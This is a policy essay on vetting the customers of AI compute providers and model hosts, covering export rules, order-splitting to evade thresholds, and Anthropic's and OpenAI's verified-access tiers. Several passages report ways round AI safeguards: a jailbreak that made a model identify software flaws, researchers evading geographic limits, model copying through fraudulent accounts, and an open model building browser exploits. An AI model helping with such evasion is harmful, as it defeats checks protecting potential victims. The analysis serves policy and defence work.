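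Governments do not know exactly how many data centres could host a large training run. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for such a run, but only a minority of them contain AI chips. By contrast, the telephone register gives the FCC a list of the companies it is supposed to supervise, even if it is full of poor filings.

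Before November 2026, a Chinese company renting chips abroad was not in itself evidence of careless vetting, because the provider had usually broken no export rule and nobody had told it to ask who owned the customer. BIS gave existing services a deadline to get licences, so the government clearly believed such rentals were taking place. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is a more suspicious case. US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. But that suspicion is about what happened to the chips, so it doesn't show what checks a provider made before renting out computing.

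Two penalties against suppliers of other technology show how vetting can fail when a large sale is at stake. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the case of Cadence, which sells software for designing chips. One of its customers was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on its blacklist, the Entity List. Cadence's lawyers noticed the warning signs and worked to drop the customer. But like the telephone supplier in the Indiana messages, Cadence then supplied a connected firm despite what it knew. In July 2025 it admitted 61 violations and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million.

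The other case involved Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories. After BIS blacklisted one of its customers, the company moved some assembly and testing to South Korea to keep the business. Its staff wrongly concluded that American controls no longer applied. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million.

### The premises for large and small customers

Premise 1, that a provider loses money by refusing a customer, depends on how scarce chips are. Suppose a developer offers $50 million for a training run and the provider would keep 20 per cent as profit. Spending $20,000 to investigate the customer's owners would barely reduce the $10 million profit, but refusing the order would lose all of it. Egan and Heim observed in 2023 that customers had to request large numbers of chips in advance because there were not enough. When other customers are waiting, a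 provider that refuses one developer can rent the same chips to the next and lose very little. If companies build more data centres than they can fill, refusal becomes expensive again.

Identity checks are a burden on small rentals, as they are on cheap domain names. If a customer spends $200 and the provider keeps $40, a $5 check takes an eighth of the profit and may drive away an honest student who wants a chip for the afternoon. The provider will probably check little beyond whether the payment card works. Expensive checks on all such customers would also be hard to justify because most of them pose no danger.

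The penalty in the Applied Materials case was twice the value of the transactions, the most the law allowed. If V is the value of a contract, m the provider's profit margin and p the chance that the enforcer catches a violation, a fine on that scale deters a provider that cares only about money when

p × 2V > m × V, which is the same as p > m / 2.

To deter violations at a margin of 20 per cent, the enforcer must catch more than one in ten, whether the contract is worth $1 million or $50 million. Losing access to future chips is a larger threat. BIS warned that data centres that continue to serve Chinese companies without a licence may "face future export restrictions", and a provider that cannot buy new chips will soon have little that developers want to rent.

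This threat also weakens Premise 2, that a rival will serve a refused customer. Chip sellers must now refuse to supply certain data centres that lack a licence. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so this duty could work better than one that depends on thousands of telephone companies. But it applies to sellers of controlled chips only when they know, or should realise, what the data centre will do. Refused developers could also turn to Chinese providers that use Chinese chips, or build their own data centres.

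Customers with large training runs also find it harder to switch providers, because they need thousands of chips in one place, linked by very fast connections. A provider's sales staff usually negotiate such orders, and few rivals can fill them at short notice. Small customers can easily move from a large cloud to a specialist, or from there to a marketplace, much as the customer who tired of Telnyx's questions moved to Clicksend. If a reseller stands in between, the original provider may not learn that anyone has moved.

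Premise 3, that lax vetting is hard to see, applies more strongly to computing than to phone calls or card sales. A provider can hardly overlook a customer that uses 10,000 chips for a month, but outsiders may never learn of that customer. Egan and Heim ask how a regulator would identify a provider that fails to carry out the checks, especially since the provider knows far more about the technology. Victims of fraudulent calls and card sales complain, and their complaints lead investigators back to the seller, but letting the wrong customer train a model prompts no such complaints.

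Regulators could test small rentals cheaply with undercover orders, as researchers did with DNA sellers, but they could hardly place a fake order for $50 million. For large rentals, they could audit the provider's accounts. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours to sell in a 30-day month. If its records show 5 million going to named customers, the operator should be able to account for the other 2.2 million as idle time, repairs or its own use. Egan and Heim also suggest spot checks and financial rewards for employees who report violations. A large contract needs sales staff, engineers and lawyers, so several people would know about a suspicious one.

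BIS is a stronger enforcer than an industry board, because it rents out no chips and does not need its targets' votes. Miller & Chevalier report that its enforcement budget rose by $44 million for 2026 and that it has asked for an increase of $215 million for 2027, which would more than double the enforcement team. When BIS is reluctant to enforce, the reason is trade policy. In September 2025 it extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed company, which would have made it harder for listed companies to buy through subsidiaries with different names. Less than two months later it suspended the extension because of trade negotiations with China and moved the effective date to 10 November 2026.

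BIS (2026) announced, unusually, that the remote-access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This raises doubts about how keen BIS is to enforce the rule, though the wording may mean only that other departments took the lead. The government also wants American companies to sell AI technology abroad, and a data centre operator that loses its chips may become a customer of Huawei. Premise 4 therefore holds in part for large foreign providers. For small rentals, BIS is more likely to lack the staff to enforce the rule than the will.

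Banking offers a precedent. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in America's Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp increase in reports, but also to more evasion by customers, who divided their cash into deposits too small to report.

### An order divided among five providers

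Customers could divide an order for computing in the same way. In an invented example, a scheme like Egan and Heim's sets its threshold at 5 million chip-hours, with the first warning at 2.5 million. A company asks one provider for 6 million chip-hours. The provider finds the company's owner on the American blacklist, refuses the order and reports it to the Commerce Department. The owner then uses five new companies to rent 1.2 million chip-hours each from five other providers. Each order is below the warning level, so none of the five providers receives a warning. Several records would reveal the connection, but different organisations hold them.

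| Record | What it would reveal | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The original refusal | The owner, and how much computing the company wanted | The first provider and the Commerce Department |
| Ownership of the five new companies | The same person behind all of them | Each provider, but only if it asks customers below the threshold |
| Payments | Money from a common source | The customers' banks, and each provider for its own bills |
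| Orders and use | Similar orders that begin at about the same time | Each provider, for its own part |
| Network traffic | Data moving between the five sites | Each provider, for its own customer's connections |

The Commerce Department knows about the refusal but not about the five smaller orders, because the scheme does not require anyone to report them. The five providers that received those orders don't know about the refusal. A question about earlier refusals, like the one the FCC has proposed, would not help, because the new companies have none to report.

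Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customer lists using private set intersection, which lets two firms find the entries that appear on both lists without showing each other the rest. Comparing company names alone would miss the five companies, whose names differ, so the lists would need to include the owners' identity numbers. Providers would collect these only from customers near the threshold. Competitors would also need confidence that antitrust law allows the exchange, and Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on this.

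A lower threshold for identifying owners would be simpler. If providers had to identify the owner of every customer who used more than 500,000 chip-hours and send the totals to the Commerce Department, the department could add up the five orders and find that one owner had used 6 million chip-hours. The cost would depend on how many customers fall between the two limits. Egan and Heim expect few, because they think most customers use either far less or far more than a leading model needs. Providers could check this prediction against their own bills before a rule relied on it.

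The November rule deals with part of the problem. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network as a single system. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's order among its linked sites. Five unrelated operators would probably each count only their own share unless their sites were linked. Each must still investigate its customers and seek a licence if it knows its service will cross the limit.

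Dividing an order can also slow training, because the chips must constantly exchange results and slow connections between distant data centres can leave many of them waiting. The five orders would be a poor substitute for a single cluster if the customer wanted to train one very large model. They would work much better for running finished models or many small experiments, or for preparing data, since separate groups of chips can do such work independently. Google DeepMind and others have developed training methods that need less communication between sites, and as these improve, customers will find it easier to avoid a threshold applied to each provider separately.

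Customers who use shell companies, which exist mainly to hide their owners, may be the hardest to detect. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal requirement due to begin in January 2024 would help by making American companies report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from it. If the five new companies were American, each provider would have to find out for itself who owned its customer.

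## Screening the users of hosted AI models

A customer that only wants to use a finished AI model can pay a model host instead of renting chips. The host runs the model on its own machines and sends back the answers. It can usually read the customer's requests, so it knows more about what the customer is doing than a compute provider does. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic limited their fullest help with advanced biology and with finding and exploiting software flaws to customers who have shown who they are and why they need it. Anyone can buy the ordinary service. However, a refused customer may be able to download a rival model for free.

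### What each kind of host can see

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their own models for paying customers. A developer has the customer's account and payment details, and it also has the customer's requests unless it has agreed not to keep them. It can refuse a request, pass it to a weaker model or close the account.

Platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry run models made by several developers, and many smaller firms sell products built on another company's model. The platform knows who its paying customers are, but the developer may know nothing about the people using its model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires a platform's customers to apply to Anthropic directly and link their cloud accounts, so Anthropic decides whom to approve even though the platform makes the sale. The arrangement works only if the platform supports it. Anthropic normally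 requires that its staff be able to review automated safety warnings. Bedrock does not yet allow this, so for now only Bedrock customers with an exemption from data storage can join. OpenAI already offers restricted security models through Bedrock.

Other sites, such as Hugging Face, distribute model files for download. These models are "open-weight", meaning that their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The site's operator can see which account downloads a file, and can delete the file or let the uploader approve each request for it. But the operator cannot see what anyone does with a copy or take the copy back, and an approved user can pass the file to others.

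### Why hosts check security professionals

A bank's engineer might ask a model to find a way into the bank's payment software in order to fix the weakness, but a thief could make the same request. Anthropic therefore uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests to its Claude models and block those that might help an attacker. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

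In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people a month ask for help with security work, and 100 of them are criminals. A classifier that blocks 99 of the criminals and one in ten honest users would block 9,990 honest people, so about 99% of the people it blocks would be innocent. If identity checks restored access to nine-tenths of those honest people, 999 would remain blocked. Telephone companies vet customers to find the few they should refuse, whereas vetting here restores access to honest people the classifier has already blocked.

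Demand for less-restricted access was clear by August 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. In February, OpenAI had started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber with automated identity checks, and it later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced the current arrangement, with a Daybreak Blue tier for everyday defence and a Daybreak Red tier for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research.

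Anthropic has three access tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Only some of Anthropic's requirements are similar to OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
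|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals for Defense Access; organisations for any tier | Individuals for Daybreak Blue; organisations for either tier |
| Identity | Physical government photo ID, possibly a live selfie; registration number for an organisation | Government ID and further identity checks for individuals |
| Account security | For Defense Access, login with more than one factor and access keys replaced weekly, with stricter rules from 15 December 2026 | Hardware-backed passkey for individuals since September 2026 |
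| Evidence for offensive work | Published lists, such as an accreditation, certified testers or a redacted test report | Information about the organisation, its abilities and its plans, as OpenAI requests |
| Serving outside customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Barred under Daybreak; a separate partner programme exists |
| Most restricted access | Reviewed with the US government; at most 25 users | Separate approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model |

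Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes OpenAI's identity checks. Neither firm's published requirements give credit for passing the other's checks, so a testing company that wants both models must apply twice. Both firms separate defensive from offensive work and keep individuals out of the higher tiers, but they set these rules independently, as the cloud companies' abuse teams do, and the rules are not a shared vetting scheme.

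Anthropic's evidence rules are stricter than those of the early telephone register, where some companies uploaded a screenshot instead of a plan. Anthropic prefers links to public registries and certification directories, and usually rejects screenshots and LinkedIn profiles. A small testing firm without an accreditation must have registered its business at least a year ago, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. A criminal could buy a year-old company, but faking the certified testers would be harder. For security precautions such as background checks on staff, Anthropic relies on the organisation's own declaration, which is much weaker evidence.

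Resale is the other weak point. OpenAI forbids approved customers to resell or pass on access. Anthropic will consider a service in which the approved firm's staff run the model and give clients only finished work, or a defensive product whose users can't direct the model. It does not yet accept products that let outside customers write their own requests. It also caps the number of approved people in each organisation, at 75 for Red Team Access. If an organisation using the programme through Anthropic's developer console exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose the special access, without an investigation or vote, until the number is back within the cap.

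### Biology, borders and bans

Access is more restricted for biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company's Fable model redirects requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, Opus 5, and so "isn't yet usable for professional biology research". IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that vetted researchers can seek looser limits through an invitation-only Anthropic programme.

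An organisation applying under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* must prove its identity, the applicant's authority to act for it, and a research purpose that fits its mission. The contract requires the customer to report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and to compensate OpenAI if a third party wins damages because someone used the access in breach of the terms. Card acquirers pass their fines on to merchants in much the same way. Both arrangements are limited by what the customer can pay, and a small laboratory could not pay for a serious accident. OpenAI separately offers GPT-Rosalind, a model built for drug discovery and other life sciences. It has been available globally to eligible organisations since September 2026, although the academic plan covers only laboratories at American universities.

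Hosts also refuse customers because of where they are. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI was tightening its restrictions on high-risk organisations and places. Such limits work only if the host knows the customer's real location. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, citing *The New York Times*, reports that in 2026 Anthropic cut off a group of researchers who had got around its geographic limits and hidden the purpose of their biology work. Anthropic does not know whether they were trying to develop a dangerous pathogen, but it acted on the concealment, which is easier to establish than a purpose.

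Nationality is even harder to verify. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its ordinary identity check would not have solved the problem. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the check accepts driving licences, and most of these do not state nationality.

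Users who think Anthropic has wrongly banned them can appeal to its safeguards team, and applicants whom the security programme turns down can reapply after seven days. Neither process includes a review by anyone outside Anthropic.

### Accounts that copy a model

Hosts have cooperated most visibly against customers who harm the hosts themselves. One such harm is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A competitor that collects enough answers from a closed model can build a cheaper one with similar abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this. RoboRhythms' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Just United Against Chinese AI Theft* reports Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

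The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Over two months, that would be 11 a day, no more than an enthusiastic subscriber might send. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares many accounts, and if the operator also has accounts at OpenAI and Google, each company sees only part of it.

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three rivals had begun to share information about attempts to copy their models. They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* shows that it still had these six members when its director testified to Congress. None of the Chinese developers that publish strong open-weight models is a member.

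The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the categories as flaws in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A threat here means an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. This includes using false accounts to copy a model and tricking a model into dropping its safeguards. It does not obviously include a properly verified customer using a model to break into a hospital's computer systems, though this harms the hospital far more than the model's host.

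The Forum's description includes no duty to refuse customers whom other members have expelled and no penalty for sharing nothing. Each company apparently decides for itself how to respond to a warning. The Forum resembles the telephone industry's traceback group but lacks the FCC's backing.

Antitrust law may also limit what the members can tell one another. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, expects the law to hamper the work against distillation because the government's 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats does not cover sensitive business information.

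Distillation is an exception to premise 1, that the harm of accepting a customer falls on others, because the host loses the value of its own research. Rival hosts therefore have a reason to cooperate without an enforcer, as the criminal payment processors did when they shared blacklists of investigators. Preventing distillation also helps everyone else slightly, because if a company that publishes its weights copies a closed model's ability to break into computers, anyone the closed hosts refuse can use it.

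### The government's part in choosing users

The June shutdown began with a test by researchers at Amazon, which competes with Anthropic and also sells access to its models. They found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. The government learned of their report and issued the order. Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique, the department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

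Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers who take part may have to give the government up to 30 days' access before a wider release, according to a summary by the law firm Skadden. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using tests that may be classified. Developers can also work with the government to select the "trusted partners" who receive a model early. According to Mondaq, this gives the government a role in deciding "who gets early access".

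Officials do not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, and Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who was on the list. A company left out cannot easily tell whether it failed a test or was never considered.

The firms still decide which ordinary customers to accept, except that Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. This is the closest the industry comes to government screening of individual customers, and it covers only teams that want to test the most critical systems.

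The government showed little reluctance to enforce in June, which counts against Premise 4. But it punished a flaw in the safeguards, not Anthropic's vetting of customers. The voluntary framework has no published penalty for a host that admits the wrong user. A careless host therefore faces a small chance of a sudden, very large penalty, for reasons that may have little to do with whom it admits.

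### What a refused user can download

Premise 2, that a rival will serve a refused customer, is stronger for AI models than for any of the other services, because the user can run a free model on their own computer. How much this matters depends on how good the best free models are, and measurements of their quality differ.

| Measure | How far the best open-weight models trail closed ones |
|---|---|
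| Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, mid-2026 | About 2 to 3.5 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index, on which open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares each open model with the first closed model to reach the same score. By that method, the gap had shrunk from almost ten months at the end of 2024. The benchmark figures come from *How far behind are open models?*, which found that open models lagged much further on tests whose questions are not public. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or the test's questions can leak into the training data, so the private tests are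 probably the better guide to performance on a new task.

By any of these measures, screening delays a refused user by months rather than years. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability in June and the gap matched the average on Epoch's index, the user could get an equally capable free model around October. Defenders can use the time to repair their systems, which is why OpenAI describes its programme as a race against a closing window.

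These are averages over many abilities, and a particular ability may already be available in weaker models. When Anthropic investigated Amazon's report, it found that weaker models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the problem Amazon reported was minor. But others could repeat the test on Kimi, and staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were strong.

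A later and more worrying report, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* on 29 October 2026, describes how GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z AI, used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, each needing only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000. Refusing the same request at a closed host would do little to stop a criminal with that much money. Firefox's users would gain more if the fixes reached them sooner.

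Closed models have a clearer lead in other areas. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed developers can stay ahead in agents, which carry out long tasks for a user, partly because they can train on their customers' feedback. It also predicts that open models will spread in repetitive work.

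The best candidates for screening are therefore long, difficult attacks that a model carries out largely by itself. In the invented example, the classifier refused 99 criminals. If 80 of them wanted help that an open-weight model also gives, the refusals stopped only 19, a small benefit for blocking 9,990 honest people. If no open-weight model can do the task yet, the refusals stop all 99 until one can.

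Anthropic is already drafting a similar test with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, as part of a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Under its current proposal, one criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others can find the jailbreak. A host could apply the first criterion to its list of screened abilities and remove each ability once free models have it. OpenAI does something similar. Daybreak Blue customers get fewer refusals from older models such as GPT-5.5, but only Daybreak Red customers get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra.

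A refused user who turns to an open-weight model still needs a machine to run it on. The strongest of these models are too large for an ordinary computer, so many people use them through a platform, which can read and refuse requests as a developer can. Screening there would reach users who lack the money or skill to rent chips and set up the model themselves, but the attacker with $1,000 could soon get around it by renting a machine for an afternoon.

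### Refusing the request and keeping the customer

A model host loses less business by screening customers than a telephone company does. Fable 5 passes blocked cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, and an applicant who fails Anthropic's security check keeps the ordinary service. The host loses some usage and goodwill, but not the whole account to a rival. Identity checks on everyone would risk losing whole accounts, because a student who wants help with an essay may leave when asked for a passport.

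The risk of losing honest customers by refusing their requests can still push hosts towards leniency. When Anthropic strengthened its classifier in June, it warned that the change would flag more harmless requests during routine programming, and programmers are among its most valuable customers. A rival with a looser filter would look better to them in their daily work. Hosts face less pressure to loosen vetting, since few honest programmers ever need to apply for it.

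Premise 3, that lax vetting is hard to see, holds for how hosts admit customers but much less for how their models refuse requests. Anyone with an account can test whether a model refuses a dangerous request, as Amazon's researchers did. Outsiders cannot tell whether a host checked a testing firm's certificates before admitting it, and the two firms' programme pages give no totals for applicants, rejections or expulsions. An enforcer could test admissions by applying to every host as a fictitious firm with a false accreditation and publishing the results.

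A company that hosts an AI model can see much of what its customers do with it. Anthropic normally requires everyone in its security programme to let it store their requests, so that it can look for misuse afterwards. A telephone company can count a customer's calls but does not normally listen to them, so a host has less excuse than a telephone company for missing an attack by a verified customer.

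### For and against one standard

Anthropic makes the fullest case for a common standard. After the June shutdown it offered to work with the government and its competitors on a "shared, voluntary security and evaluation standard", and it argued that the eventual rules should be law and "applied equally" to the leading developers. Its proposal mainly concerns models and their safeguards, but the same reasoning applies to vetting users. A criminal with a forged certificate can try one host after another, and an honest tester has to prove the same facts to each of them. One list of acceptable evidence would save the tester work, and a rule that bound every leading host would keep them from competing for customers by asking fewer questions.

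Privacy is one objection. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports advocates' concerns about AI companies requiring identity data from millions of users, and notes that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about concentrating such data with vendors. Anthropic says that its contractor, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, that Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, such as during an appeal, and that it never trains models on them. These assurances address misuse by Anthropic better than theft from Persona. If a common standard led every host to use the same contractor, one theft could expose the data of all their verified users.

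Some researchers would also be shut out. An independent expert in breaking into systems, however skilled, can get only the lowest tier from either company because the higher tiers are for organisations. CyberScoop expected the tighter safeguards on Fable 5 to make defensive work harder for everyone without special access. Anthropic says individuals can apply for Defense Access and should hear within two days, but its Red Team reviews are already running past their two-week target. A shared standard would worsen the access problem if one host's mistaken refusal led others to refuse, as could happen to small carriers under the FCC's plan.

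According to Fortune, smaller AI developers are unhappy that the government is keeping its framework private after writing it with the companies that attended the White House meetings. Private rules that large companies helped to write could easily favour those companies, even if nobody intends it. Publishing the criteria would address most of this complaint, although the government may have reason to keep some of the tests secret. Small developers also have fewer staff to examine applicants, so a fair standard would apply only to hosts whose models are more capable than those anyone can download.

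The last objection is that users may respond to identity checks by moving to other services, as Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* suggests. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but argues that they reduce the risk in combination with its other safeguards. That is a reasonable defence of checks on the strongest abilities, because a refused user must wait months for an equivalent, but a poor defence of checks on ordinary use, because the provider can no longer monitor a user who moves to a downloaded model. Anthropic could notice the biology researchers' concealment only because they were still using its service.
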